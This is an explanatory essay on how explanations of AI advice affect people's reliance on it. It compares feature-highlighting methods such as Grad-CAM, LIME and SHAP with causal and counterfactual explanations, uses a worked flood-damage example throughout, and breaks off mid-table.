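# Causal and feature-highlighting explanations as grounds for accepting or rejecting AI advice

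## What must an explanation do for someone who has to accept or reject AI advice?

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system recommends an answer on a single case and a person makes the final decision. Hospitals, schools and businesses use such systems. Researchers in explainable AI, which tries to make AI output intelligible to people, have devised many kinds of explanation to accompany the advice. They hope that people who see the grounds for a recommendation can tell whether to accept it. Human oversight of AI rests on the same hope, because a person who approves every output gives no protection against the wrong ones.

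For example, a relief agency may need a damage grade for every house in a flooded town to decide where to send its few inspectors. It has satellite images from before the flood and from the day after. An AI system compares the two images of one house and advises "major damage". The advice comes with an explanation, which may be a heatmap (a coloured overlay marking the parts of the image that counted most for the output) or a statement of how the flood caused the damage, such as that water stood above the floor for a day and soaked the walls. An analyst looks at the images, the advice and the explanation, then enters a grade, which may differ from the AI's. Weeks later, an engineer inspects the house and determines the correct grade.

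The analyst has to decide without the engineer, and she doesn't have time to study every house from scratch. If she did, the agency would not need the AI. So an explanation is useful to her only if it helps her tell good advice from bad with less work than studying each house herself.

### Four outcomes

Suppose the house has major damage, so the advice is correct. If the analyst accepts it, the inspectors go where the agency needs them. If she rejects it, a family is left waiting in a badly damaged house. Rejecting correct advice is called *underreliance*. Now suppose the house is sound, so the advice is wrong. If she rejects it, she has caught an error. If she accepts it, the inspectors waste a morning. Accepting wrong advice is called *overreliance*.

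*Appropriate reliance* means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) ties the term to a person's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Rejecting wrong advice does not always lead to the right answer. An analyst choosing among four damage grades can correctly reject "major damage" and still pick the wrong one of the other three. Most experiments allow only two possible answers, so rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one.

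A more ambitious goal is *complementary performance*, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone. They seldom achieve this. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which the combination did worse on average than the better of the two alone. They also cite a meta-analysis which found that AI assistance improved people's performance but explanations did not improve it further.

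### More agreement or better judgment?

Accuracy alone is not enough to judge an explanation, because people can make more correct decisions without getting better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose an AI predicts whether each of 100 houses has major damage and is right about 80 of them. Three equally skilled analysts then grade all 100 houses. One sees only the AI's advice, one sees the advice with explanation A, and one sees the advice with explanation B.

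| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Advice accepted in all | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 56 | 10 | 66 | 66 |
| With explanation A | 68 | 7 | 81 | 75 |
| With explanation B | 60 | 15 | 65 | 75 |

Both explanations raise the score from 66 to 75. Explanation A does so only by making the analyst agree with the AI more often. She accepts right advice 85% of the time instead of 70%, and wrong advice 65% of the time instead of 50%. Both rates rise by 15 points, so her acceptance is no better a guide to whether the advice is right than before. She gains 12 houses where the AI was right and loses 3 where it was wrong, a net gain of 9, because the AI is usually right. With explanation B, she agrees with the AI almost as often as she did without an explanation, but she accepts more of its right advice and less of its wrong advice.

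The difference matters when the AI becomes less accurate. Suppose the agency uses the same system in a region with unfamiliar buildings, where it is right about only 40 houses in 100, and the analysts accept right and wrong advice at the same rates as before. The analyst with no explanation now gets 58 houses right, the one with explanation A gets 55, and the one with explanation B still gets 75. An experimenter who had measured only accuracy in the first town would have had no reason to prefer B.

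Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* that people who cannot tell right advice from wrong still raise their expected accuracy by following the AI "blindly" more often. This holds for an AI that is right more than half the time on a two-way choice. Higher accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that people can tell right advice from wrong, and neither does the rate of agreement. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two times in three and people who follow it two times in three. Their joint accuracy could be 100%, if they override only the wrong recommendations, or 33.3%, if they override only right ones.

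The experiment by Mishra and colleagues included something close to explanation A. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria, all with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, whether the asking price in a listing was reasonable or too high. Three automotive experts had determined the correct answers. The advice came from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model, and the researchers chose the listings so that it was right on exactly 75% of them. Half the participants also saw short model-generated arguments for the advice.

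The texts raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%. People who saw them accepted correct advice more often, 74.6% of the time against 69.9%. They rejected wrong advice slightly less often, 37.7% against 40.0%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The experiment gives no good evidence that the texts helped people spot errors, though it was too small to rule out a small effect. Across all conditions, participants overrode the AI on 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. The best-performing group made the correct decision 66.9% of the time, compared with the 75% they would have scored by accepting all the advice.

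### Faithfulness and plausibility

An analyst can believe an explanation that doesn't describe what happened inside the AI. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) therefore distinguishes *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output.

Suppose the heatmap for the flooded house highlights a sagging roof. A human assessor would look there too, so the analyst finds the explanation convincing. But the AI may have responded to the brown water in the street, and would have advised "major damage" for any house on that street, whatever the condition of its roof. In that case the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, which Jacovi and Goldberg think may be the worst case. A heatmap that highlighted the street would look odd, which would give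 the analyst a reason to doubt the advice.

Neither property shows whether the advice is right. A faithful explanation can accompany a wrong grade, and the brown water may surround a house that really is ruined. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model was correct. Researchers often score plausibility by how closely the model's highlights resemble people's, and a model can score high however often it is wrong. An analyst who accepts advice because its explanation is plausible will therefore also accept much wrong advice, unless plausible explanations are rarer when the AI is wrong.

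Language models widen the gap, since they can supply a fluent justification for almost any output. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) describes their explanations of their own answers as plausible by default because of how developers train them, and calls evaluating faithfulness an open problem. Existing tests can show that a particular explanation is unfaithful, or estimate how much of the reasoning came after the answer, but they cannot confirm that an explanation is faithful.

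### Why ratings and prediction tests mislead

Measuring decisions takes time and money, so researchers have often used easier measures. Some ask people how much they trust or like the system. Others show people the explanation and have them predict the AI's output, on the theory that anyone who can predict a system understands it. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether either substitute gives the same results as measuring decisions directly.

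Two experiments used the same materials. Participants looked at 24 photographs of plates of food and judged whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients in each. The "AI" was a simulation set to be right 75% of the time. It explained its advice either by showing four photographs of other plates it classed as similar or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised. Participants who got explanations saw one kind for half the session and the other for the rest.

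In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. They did equally well with both kinds of explanation (64% correct), but they trusted the AI more when it showed photographs, and 62% said they would rather work with that version.

The second experiment had 102 people decide about the fat for themselves. Those without AI got 46% right, those with advice alone 68%, and those with advice and explanations 74%, which is about what the simulated AI would have scored on its own. This time 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients, reversing the earlier preference, and they also rated it more trustworthy (3.68 against 3.44 on a five-point scale). But when the advice was wrong, people reached the right answer 63% of the time with photographs and 48% with ingredient lists. When the advice was right, accuracy did not differ reliably between the two.

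So an interface designer who ran only the prediction test would have seen no difference in performance, and one who relied on trust ratings from the real task would have chosen the explanation that let more errors through. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the two tasks led people to put in different amounts of effort. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but they can judge the food without doing so. Using an ingredient list takes some thought, so many people may have just accepted the advice. When the researchers had 11 more people do the real task while talking aloud, 8 preferred the photographs, as in the prediction test, possibly because talking forced them to pay attention.

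The baseline groups were small (18 people without AI and 19 with advice alone), and nobody's health depended on the answers. On the other hand, the researchers ran both experiments a second time and got the same main results. Later work on ratings points the same way:

- In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people who felt more related to the AI, on a scale that included questions about trust, were more accurate (a correlation of 0.26) and also more overreliant (0.22). That is what one would expect if they simply agreed with it more.
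- *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, found that people who reported more willingness to rely on an AI did follow its advice more often, but the ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation. Following advice more often is in any case not the same as following it when it is right.
- Users in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reported satisfaction with "placebic" explanations, which have the form of an explanation and no useful content. Satisfaction correlated only weakly with how well they did on a test.
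- *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) found that explanations people could act on raised their scores, while the survey answers showed no significant difference between groups.

The last two studies measured how well people learned or performed a task, which is slightly different from the analyst's task of deciding whether to accept or reject advice. They are still evidence against using satisfaction as a proxy for any other outcome.

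### What researchers measure now

Practice has improved, but researchers have not agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured it through behaviour. Accuracy was still the most common measure, used in 16 experiments. Thirteen reported overreliance and only 8 reported underreliance, so a method that makes people distrust all advice can look better than it should.

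About half the studies use a finer pair of measures, which require the person to answer once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, give the formulas, which in words come to this:

- *Relative AI reliance*: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which she switched to the AI's answer.
- *Relative self-reliance*: of the cases where she was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which she kept her own answer.

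If the analyst's initial grade is wrong on 20 houses that the AI grades correctly, and she switches to the AI's grade on 14 of them, her relative AI reliance is 0.70. If her initial grade is right on 10 houses that the AI gets wrong, and she keeps it on 4 of them, her relative self-reliance is 0.40. An explanation that persuades her equally well whether the AI is right or wrong will raise her relative AI reliance and lower her relative self-reliance.

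Both measures exclude the houses on which her first grade already matched the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that when the two agree from the start, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself. A plain count of overreliance would include any house that she and the AI misjudged independently, even though she would have made that mistake without the advice.

The finer measures require asking people for a first answer, which changes what they do. Buçinca and colleagues point to earlier work by Green and Chen in which people performed best when they had to decide on their own before seeing the recommendation. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used some such two-step procedure, 20 recruited lay people, and 7 used a simulated AI. An analyst grading a whole town's houses will usually see the advice together with each house, so her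 reliance on it may well be less appropriate than those experiments suggest.

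## What does a feature-highlighting explanation tell the reader?

A feature-highlighting explanation is based on a list of numbers, one for each part of the input. The interface displays them as colours on an image, shading on words or bars on a chart. There are several common methods for computing the numbers, and they can give different results for the same advice.

A toy version of the flood AI is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose it registers only two yes/no features of a house, water nearby (w) and an irregular roof edge (r), and outputs a score f(w,r) between 0 and 1 for "major damage":

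| | Regular roof edge | Irregular roof edge |
|---|---|---|
| No water nearby | f(0,0) = 0.10 | f(0,1) = 0.20 |
| Water nearby | f(1,0) = 0.60 | f(1,1) = 0.90 |

The house on the analyst's screen has both features and scores 0.90, so the AI advises "major damage". The explanation has to divide the credit for that score between the water and the roof.

### Removing parts of the input

The most direct method is to remove a feature and see how far the score falls. Removing the water lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.20, a loss of 0.70. Removing only the irregular roof edge lowers it from 0.90 to 0.60, a loss of 0.30. The losses add up to 1.00, more than the whole score, because the features reinforce each other. An irregular roof edge adds 0.10 to the score of a dry house but 0.30 to the score of a house near water. Removing either feature eliminates the extra 0.20, so the method counts it twice.

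Software can test how much a network relies on part of a photograph by covering that part. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) moved a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability the network gave the correct label at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the network's answer changed to "tennis ball". Plotting the probabilities by position gives a heatmap.

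Many later methods are variations on this idea. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020) sorts them by how they remove a feature, which aspect of the model's behaviour they track, and how they summarise each feature's influence. The removal step is a weak point because covering a street with a grey square does not produce an image of a dry street. If the training images contained no grey squares, the square itself may cause part of the fall in the AI's score.

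### Gradients and Grad-CAM

Masking requires a new run of the model for every patch. Gradient methods require much less computation. The gradient for a pixel is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel changed very slightly.

A gradient measures the effect of a small change in a feature, which can be a poor guide to the effect of a large one. Suppose the AI's score rises steeply with water depth over the first half metre and then levels off. For a house in a metre of water, the gradient for depth is zero, although the score would fall sharply without the water. The Integrated Gradients method addresses this by adding up the gradients at small steps from a *baseline* input, such as a black image, to the real one.

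Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced one of the best-known heatmap methods. It works on convolutional networks, a type of image model whose later layers contain stacks of small grids. Each grid records where in the image a certain pattern occurs. Grad-CAM proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the "major damage" score for every cell of every grid in the last convolutional layer.
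2. Average the gradients within each grid, which gives each grid one weight.
3. Multiply each grid by its weight and add the grids together.
4. Set negative values to zero, so that only regions favouring "major damage" remain.

In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the result was a 14 by 14 grid, which the software stretched over the photograph. On a satellite image, one cell could easily cover both a roof edge and part of the street.

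On 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation between Grad-CAM and masking was 0.254, where 1 would mean that both put the regions in the same order of importance. The older methods tested scored between 0.168 and 0.220. Grad-CAM improved on them, but its agreement with masking is still weak, given that both seem to measure the same thing.

### Local surrogate models

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, approximates the AI near the case being explained with a simpler model. The software makes many copies of the input with random parts removed, and runs the AI on each. In a text the parts are words, and in an image they are patches of similar pixels, which the software greys out. It then fits a weighted sum of the parts to the AI's scores, giving more importance to copies that resemble the original. The fitted weights are the explanation, and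 a cap on the number of parts keeps it short enough to read.

The flood example has only four possible copies. If they all count equally, the best fit gives water a weight of 0.60 and the roof 0.20, and it puts the analyst's house at 0.85 instead of 0.90. If a copy's importance drops to a third with each feature switched off, the weights become 0.65 and 0.25, and the fit puts the house at about 0.89. The explanation therefore depends partly on a setting the analyst is unlikely to know about.

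### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Start with no features, add them one at a time, and credit each with the change it makes. Since the credit depends on the order, average over all possible orders. With n features, the score of feature i is

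φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in the set, and the factor in the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly those features come before i. With two features, both shares are one half:

| | Credit to water | Credit to roof |
|---|---|---|
| Water added first | 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 |
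| Roof added first | 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The scores add up to 0.80, which is the rise from f(0,0) = 0.10 to f(1,1) = 0.90. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a model's output as a sum of contributions, only this one meets three conditions. First, the contributions must add up to the model's output, which they don't in either LIME fit above. Second, a missing feature must get a score of zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, that feature's score must not fall. An exact calculation needs the model's output for every combination of features. That means four outputs for two features but 32,768 for 15, so in practice the software estimates the scores from a sample.

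The proof makes SHAP sound more definitive than it is, because someone still has to decide what a "missing" feature means. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that different choices give very different results, and they argue that this makes the uniqueness proof meaningless. The calculation above compares the house with a dry one that has a regular roof edge. Comparing it instead with a neighbour that scores 0.60, and has water nearby and a regular roof edge, gives the roof 0.30 and the water nothing. Both results are correct, but each explains the house's score relative to a different house.

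Lundberg and Lee themselves define a missing feature through averages: the AI's expected score given only the features known so far. With correlated features this can credit something the AI never uses. Suppose half of all houses have water nearby, and those same houses have irregular roof edges. Suppose also that the AI ignores roofs and scores 0.90 with water and 0.10 without, so its average score is 0.50. Anyone who learns that a house has an irregular roof edge can infer the water, so the expected score rises to 0.90. Averaging over both orders gives the water 0.20 and the roof 0.20. *Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Value Feature Attributions* (2022) describes the same splitting of credit in linear models. (Whether any of these values deserve to be called causal is a separate dispute.)

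Testing an explanation's faithfulness doesn't necessarily settle which baseline to compare the input against. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which applies Shapley values to networks that model physical processes such as diffusion, tried two baselines on the same input. The resulting maps differed greatly, but their measured faithfulness hardly changed. The paper recommends reporting the baseline with the explanation.

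### What the analyst learns from the picture

A bar chart can show the whole calculation, which starts at the baseline of 0.10, adds 0.60 for water and 0.20 for the roof, and ends at 0.90. A heatmap leaves out the baseline and often the size of the scores too, because software commonly divides all the scores by the largest one before choosing colours. The water then appears at full strength and the roof at a third. A house with scores of 0.06 and 0.02 would get the same heatmap, although its features barely moved the AI's output. Neither the chart nor the heatmap shows that the roof matters three times as much when there is water nearby.

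If the scores are faithful, the analyst now knows that the water affected the AI's score more than the roof did. That helps, since she can look at the water first.

She doesn't know why the AI treats nearby water as a sign of damage. It may have picked up signs that water had entered the houses, or it may only have learned that houses near water tended to have high damage grades in its training data, and the bars would be the same either way. She also doesn't know what sort of water this is, because the toy AI registers both an old garden pond and a flood as "water nearby". So a sound house with a pond and an irregular roof edge also scores 0.90 and gets an identical explanation, with 0.60 for the water and 0.20 for the roof. To tell the two houses apart, she has to check the image from before the flood, and neither the scores nor the colours give her a reason to.

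### Does the picture depend on the AI at all?

All of this assumes that the highlights are faithful. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) showed that some popular heatmaps had almost nothing to do with the model they were supposed to explain. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the learned weights of image networks with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap that reflects the network should change.

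Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their heatmaps stayed the same no matter how much of the network the researchers had scrambled. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM combines it with Grad-CAM. Integrated Gradients had mixed results. The signs of its scores changed almost immediately, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the test photograph after several rounds of scrambling.

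In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise the answers. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. Adebayo and colleagues compared the failed heatmaps to the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines without a trained model. In the flood example, such a heatmap would neatly trace a broken roof whether or not the AI had learned anything about roofs, and the analyst would probably find it convincing.

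Passing the check shows only that a heatmap depends on the model in some way. Researchers still use it as a minimum requirement, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a newer kind of image model. The 2018 results also cast doubt on the earlier measure of faithfulness. Guided Grad-CAM had scored slightly higher than Grad-CAM (0.261 against 0.254) in Selvaraju and colleagues' comparison with masking.

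### What the scores cannot reveal about changes

A high score for water from SHAP or Integrated Gradients doesn't justify the analyst in concluding that deeper water would have raised the AI's output further. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such conclusions aren't justified for any method with two properties, completeness and linearity. *Completeness* means that the scores add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output for the baseline. *Linearity* means that if the model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's effect.

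Even when an AI uses only one feature, that feature's score doesn't tell the reader whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the AI's output. If the AI uses only water depth, and its output is 0.10 for a dry house and 0.70 for a house in one metre of water, completeness fixes the score for depth at 0.60, the difference between the two outputs. But the output could still be rising at one metre, or it could have peaked at half a metre and be falling. Ten more centimetres of water would raise the output in the first case and lower it in the second, and the explanation is the same in both.

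The general proof works the same way. For any behaviour near the input and any score, there is a model that has both, so a reader can't infer the behaviour from the score. The proof requires features that can take many values, so it does not cover the toy AI with its two yes/no features. It also requires a class of models flexible enough to include these cases, as ordinary neural networks are. Because this is a worst-case result, a reader of the scores has no guarantee of beating random guessing, but might still beat it on the models that people train in practice.

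Bilodeau and colleagues also tested this on five tables of data and three sets of images, with ten networks for each. They checked whether someone could tell from the scores if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in nearly every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image tests treated single pixels as features, whereas an analyst cares about patches of water and pieces of roof, so those results are less damaging than they sound.

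The Shapley arithmetic is correct despite the theorem, so water and roof still account for 0.60 and 0.20 of the rise from the chosen baseline. To find out what would happen if the input changed, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing it and running the model again, many times if necessary. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 runs detect over 90% of the cases where the model is sensitive to a small change, with no false alarms.

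*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked proof, shows that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If brown water and mud usually occur together, one version of the AI may rely on brown water and another, equally accurate, on mud. If the agency's retraining replaces one version with the other, the ranking has to change to stay faithful. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the two features unranked, and is therefore incomplete.

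### Highlights for language models

Language models have made faithfulness harder to measure. Two tests are common. *Comprehensiveness* measures how much the model's confidence drops when researchers delete the highlighted words, and *sufficiency* measures how well the prediction holds up when they keep only those words. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists these among several non-equivalent measures of faithfulness. Another, which SHAP passes by construction, checks whether the feature scores add up to the change in output.

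Deleting a highlighted passage may leave a language model's answer much the same, because the model may have learned the same facts in training. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs* (2026) found that this limited every method's comprehensiveness scores on biographical texts. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions* (2026) found that a softer version of the tests, which uses a method's scores to decide how much of each word's information to keep, can compare methods unfairly, because methods whose average scores differ keep different amounts of information. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) criticises the highlighting methods themselves. Gradients measure the effect of tiny changes, while readers are thinking of bigger ones. Masking makes changes of the right size but produces text unlike anything in the model's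 training. The remedy the paper describes for masking is to include masked text in the training.

In tests on recent models, ordinary highlights leave room for improvement. Language models often write out intermediate steps before answering, and part of the input's influence passes through those steps. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traced that influence and outperformed the ordinary approach in all 40 tests on two sets of questions, by 11% on average. The average gain on mathematics problems was 16%. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial ones.

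*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to 116 features inside a language model instead of to words, then altered each feature and measured the effect on the output. SHAP's scores correlated modestly with the size of the effect (0.26) and essentially not at all with its direction (−0.05). A simpler method, using the weights of a linear classifier, predicted direction to some extent (0.41). Bilodeau and colleagues had warned of this failure in SHAP, though their result was about a model's inputs.

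Even a faithful highlight can leave out a connection that the AI's reasoning depends on. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* gives the example of an AI checking a claim about the Rodney King riots against a piece of evidence. The most important single words might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA", but highlighting them doesn't show that the reasoning depends on matching "the most populous county in the USA" in one text with "Los Angeles County" in the other. The thesis also found that highlights that score well on faithfulness are not necessarily good indicators of whether a model used the document it was given.

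### Highlights as a debugging tool

The best case for highlights is their use by developers to find faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing the same pictures with LIME highlights, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No comparison group looked at the pictures twice without highlights, but it's hard to believe that a second look alone would have changed so many answers.

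The same paper has a more realistic example, in which a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" got 94% right on held-out messages but only 57% on web pages about the same subjects. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. Crowd workers with no training in machine learning then marked words to remove, in three rounds of under four minutes each, and the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages.

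Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to find a fault of this kind. Their network was using faces and hairstyles to tell doctors from nurses, because 78% of the doctors in its training images were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added images of female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy on a balanced test rose from 82% to 90%.

These successes don't require every highlight to be right, because a developer can look at dozens of cases, notice that snow or hairstyles keep turning up, and confirm the suspicion by retraining the model. The analyst has one house to assess and can't retrain the model, and only user studies can show whether highlights improve her decisions. Debugging with highlights also works only for faults that a highlight can show. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels any sepia-toned photograph "retro". Highlighting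 a patch can't reveal this fault because the tone covers the whole picture.

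## What makes an explanation causal?

Researchers use the word "causal" for two kinds of explanation. A *causal explanation of the model* describes which changes to the input would change the AI's output, for example "Without the visible water, the AI would not have advised 'major damage'." A *causal explanation of the case* describes how causes in the world connect what the image shows with the conclusion, for example "Flood water reached the walls and weakened them." Either can be true when the other is false. Flood water may have weakened the walls of a house even though the AI based its grade on the colour of the roof. The AI may also respond to water beside a house that never flooded.

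Both kinds rest on the same theory of causation, which starts from a model made of equations.

### Structural causal models and interventions

A *structural causal model* is a list of variables with an equation for each that gives its value in terms of its direct causes. In the version that Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use, each equation also contains some random noise, and no chain of causes may loop back on itself. A crude model of the flooded town, with yes/no variables and no noise, could have four equations:

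- flood at the house = high river *and* low ground
- visible water = flood at the house *or* old pond
- wall damage = flood at the house *and* weak walls
- irregular roof edge = wall damage *or* old sag

The model takes the river, the ground, the pond, the strength of the walls and the old sag as given.

In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2008) compare the equals sign in a structural equation to an assignment in a computer program. The right-hand side determines the left-hand side, not the reverse. Explanations need this direction, which ordinary algebra lacks. For example, the height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow, but not the other way around.

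An *intervention* sets a variable from outside by replacing its equation with a fixed value and leaving the other equations alone. Suppose the house flooded and has no pond. If a crew pumps the water away the next day, "visible water" becomes "no" but the wall damage stays. If a barrier had kept the flood out, there would have been neither visible water nor damage.

Observing a variable's value is different from setting it. An analyst who sees no water around a house can infer from the second equation that it did not flood, and from the third that its walls are sound. If the analyst had pumped the water away, neither conclusion would follow. In the usual notation, P(damage | water = no) is the probability of damage at a house where the analyst sees no water, and P(damage | do(water = no)) is the probability of damage at a house where someone has removed the water.

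### Actual causes

The equations describe what causes what in general, but the analyst needs to know about one house. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) separates general claims, such as "smoking causes lung cancer," from claims about *actual causes*, such as "this man's thirty years of smoking gave him cancer last year."

Lawyers often test for an actual cause by asking whether the outcome would have happened but for the supposed cause. The test fails when a second cause would have produced the same outcome without the first. Halpern and Pearl give the example of two fires advancing on a house. Fire A burns it down before fire B arrives. Without fire A, fire B would have destroyed the house, so fire A doesn't count as a cause under the test, although most people (and many juries) would call it the cause.

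Halpern's definition gets around this by holding some of the facts fixed. An event is an actual cause of an outcome under three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. For some set of other variables, which may be empty, the outcome would not have happened if the event had been different and those variables had kept their actual values.
3. No smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions. Otherwise "dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing" would count as the cause of a fire.

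In the example, fire B did not burn the house. If we hold that fact fixed and remove fire A, the house survives, so fire A is a cause. If we remove fire B instead, fire A burns the house whatever else we hold fixed, so fire B is not a cause. Halpern says he knows of no way to show convincingly that any such definition is the right one. He claims only that this one is simpler than earlier ones and gives sensible answers in the standard problem cases.

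Whether an event counts as a cause always depends on the chosen model. Halpern and Pearl note that even a slight difference between models can change the answer. They think this is appropriate, because people can then argue about which model describes the world better. The choice matters a great deal for the flooded house, because in a model with no variable for the pond, all visible water comes from floods.

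What counts as an explanation also depends on what the listener already knows. In the second part of their work, Halpern and Pearl define an explanation, roughly, as a fact that the listener is unsure of and that would be an actual cause if it were true. They borrow the example of a Mr Johansson, who has lung cancer after years in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who knows about his job may need to hear how asbestos fibres cause cancer, while someone who knows about asbestos needs to hear about his job. The analyst knows that the town flooded and that floods weaken walls. She doesn't know whether the water reached this house, so an explanation of the case should include that.

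### Counterfactual explanations

The AI is also a causal system, in which the features cause the score. A *counterfactual explanation* is a statement that the output would have been different if a named feature had been different. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) give the example of an AI that refuses Tom a loan but would have offered him one if he had earned at least £30,000.

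Suppose the toy flood AI advises "major damage" whenever its score is above 0.5. Its four possible outputs then give all the counterfactuals for the house on the analyst's screen:

| Change to the input | Score | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | Major damage |
| Regular roof edge | 0.60 | Major damage |
| No visible water | 0.20 | No major damage |
| Both changes | 0.10 | No major damage |

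Removing the visible water would change the advice, but making the roof edge regular would not. By Halpern's definition, the water is an actual cause of the advice and the roof edge isn't, although the Shapley calculation attributed 0.20 of the score to the roof. With this cut-off, the toy AI advises "major damage" for every house with water nearby and for no other house, so the roof never affects the advice. An analyst could not learn that from bars of 0.60 and 0.20, because the bars divide up the score without reference to the cut-off.

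For real photographs, software has to search for changes that affect the AI's answer. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that looks for a small set of *sufficient* pixels, meaning that the AI gives the same answer with everything else masked. In their experiments, these sets averaged 3% to 5% of the image. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) also describes a search for *necessary* pixels, meaning that the answer changes when the software masks them.

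In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, a network labelled a photograph "ladybug", and a small part of the photograph was enough to produce the same label. When the researchers uncovered a few more pixels, the label changed to "eft", a young newt. So a sufficient patch doesn't guarantee the same label once more of the image is visible. The explanation is still an exact causal statement about the network, even though it looks like any other highlighted patch. They don't claim that causal explanations are easier for people to interpret.

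### Are highlights already causal?

If a patch of pixels can be a causal explanation of the model, ordinary highlights may also qualify. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that Shapley values qualify, provided the software handles missing features correctly.

Lundberg and Lee's averages treat the features known so far as observations, which is how a roof that the AI ignores can get credit. Janzing and colleagues instead treat the known features as interventions. If T is the set of known features, the software sets them to their values x(T) and averages over all the values the other features take in the data, whatever x(T) may suggest about them:

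E[ f(X) | do(X(T) = x(T)) ] = E[ f(x(T), X(rest)) ]

The AI that ignores roofs illustrates the difference in the town where half the houses have both water and an irregular roof edge and the rest have neither.

| | Known features observed | Known features set |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score, nothing known | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Expected score, water known | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Expected score, irregular roof edge known | 0.90 | 0.50 |
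| Expected score, both known | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Shapley value of water | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Shapley value of roof | 0.20 | 0 |

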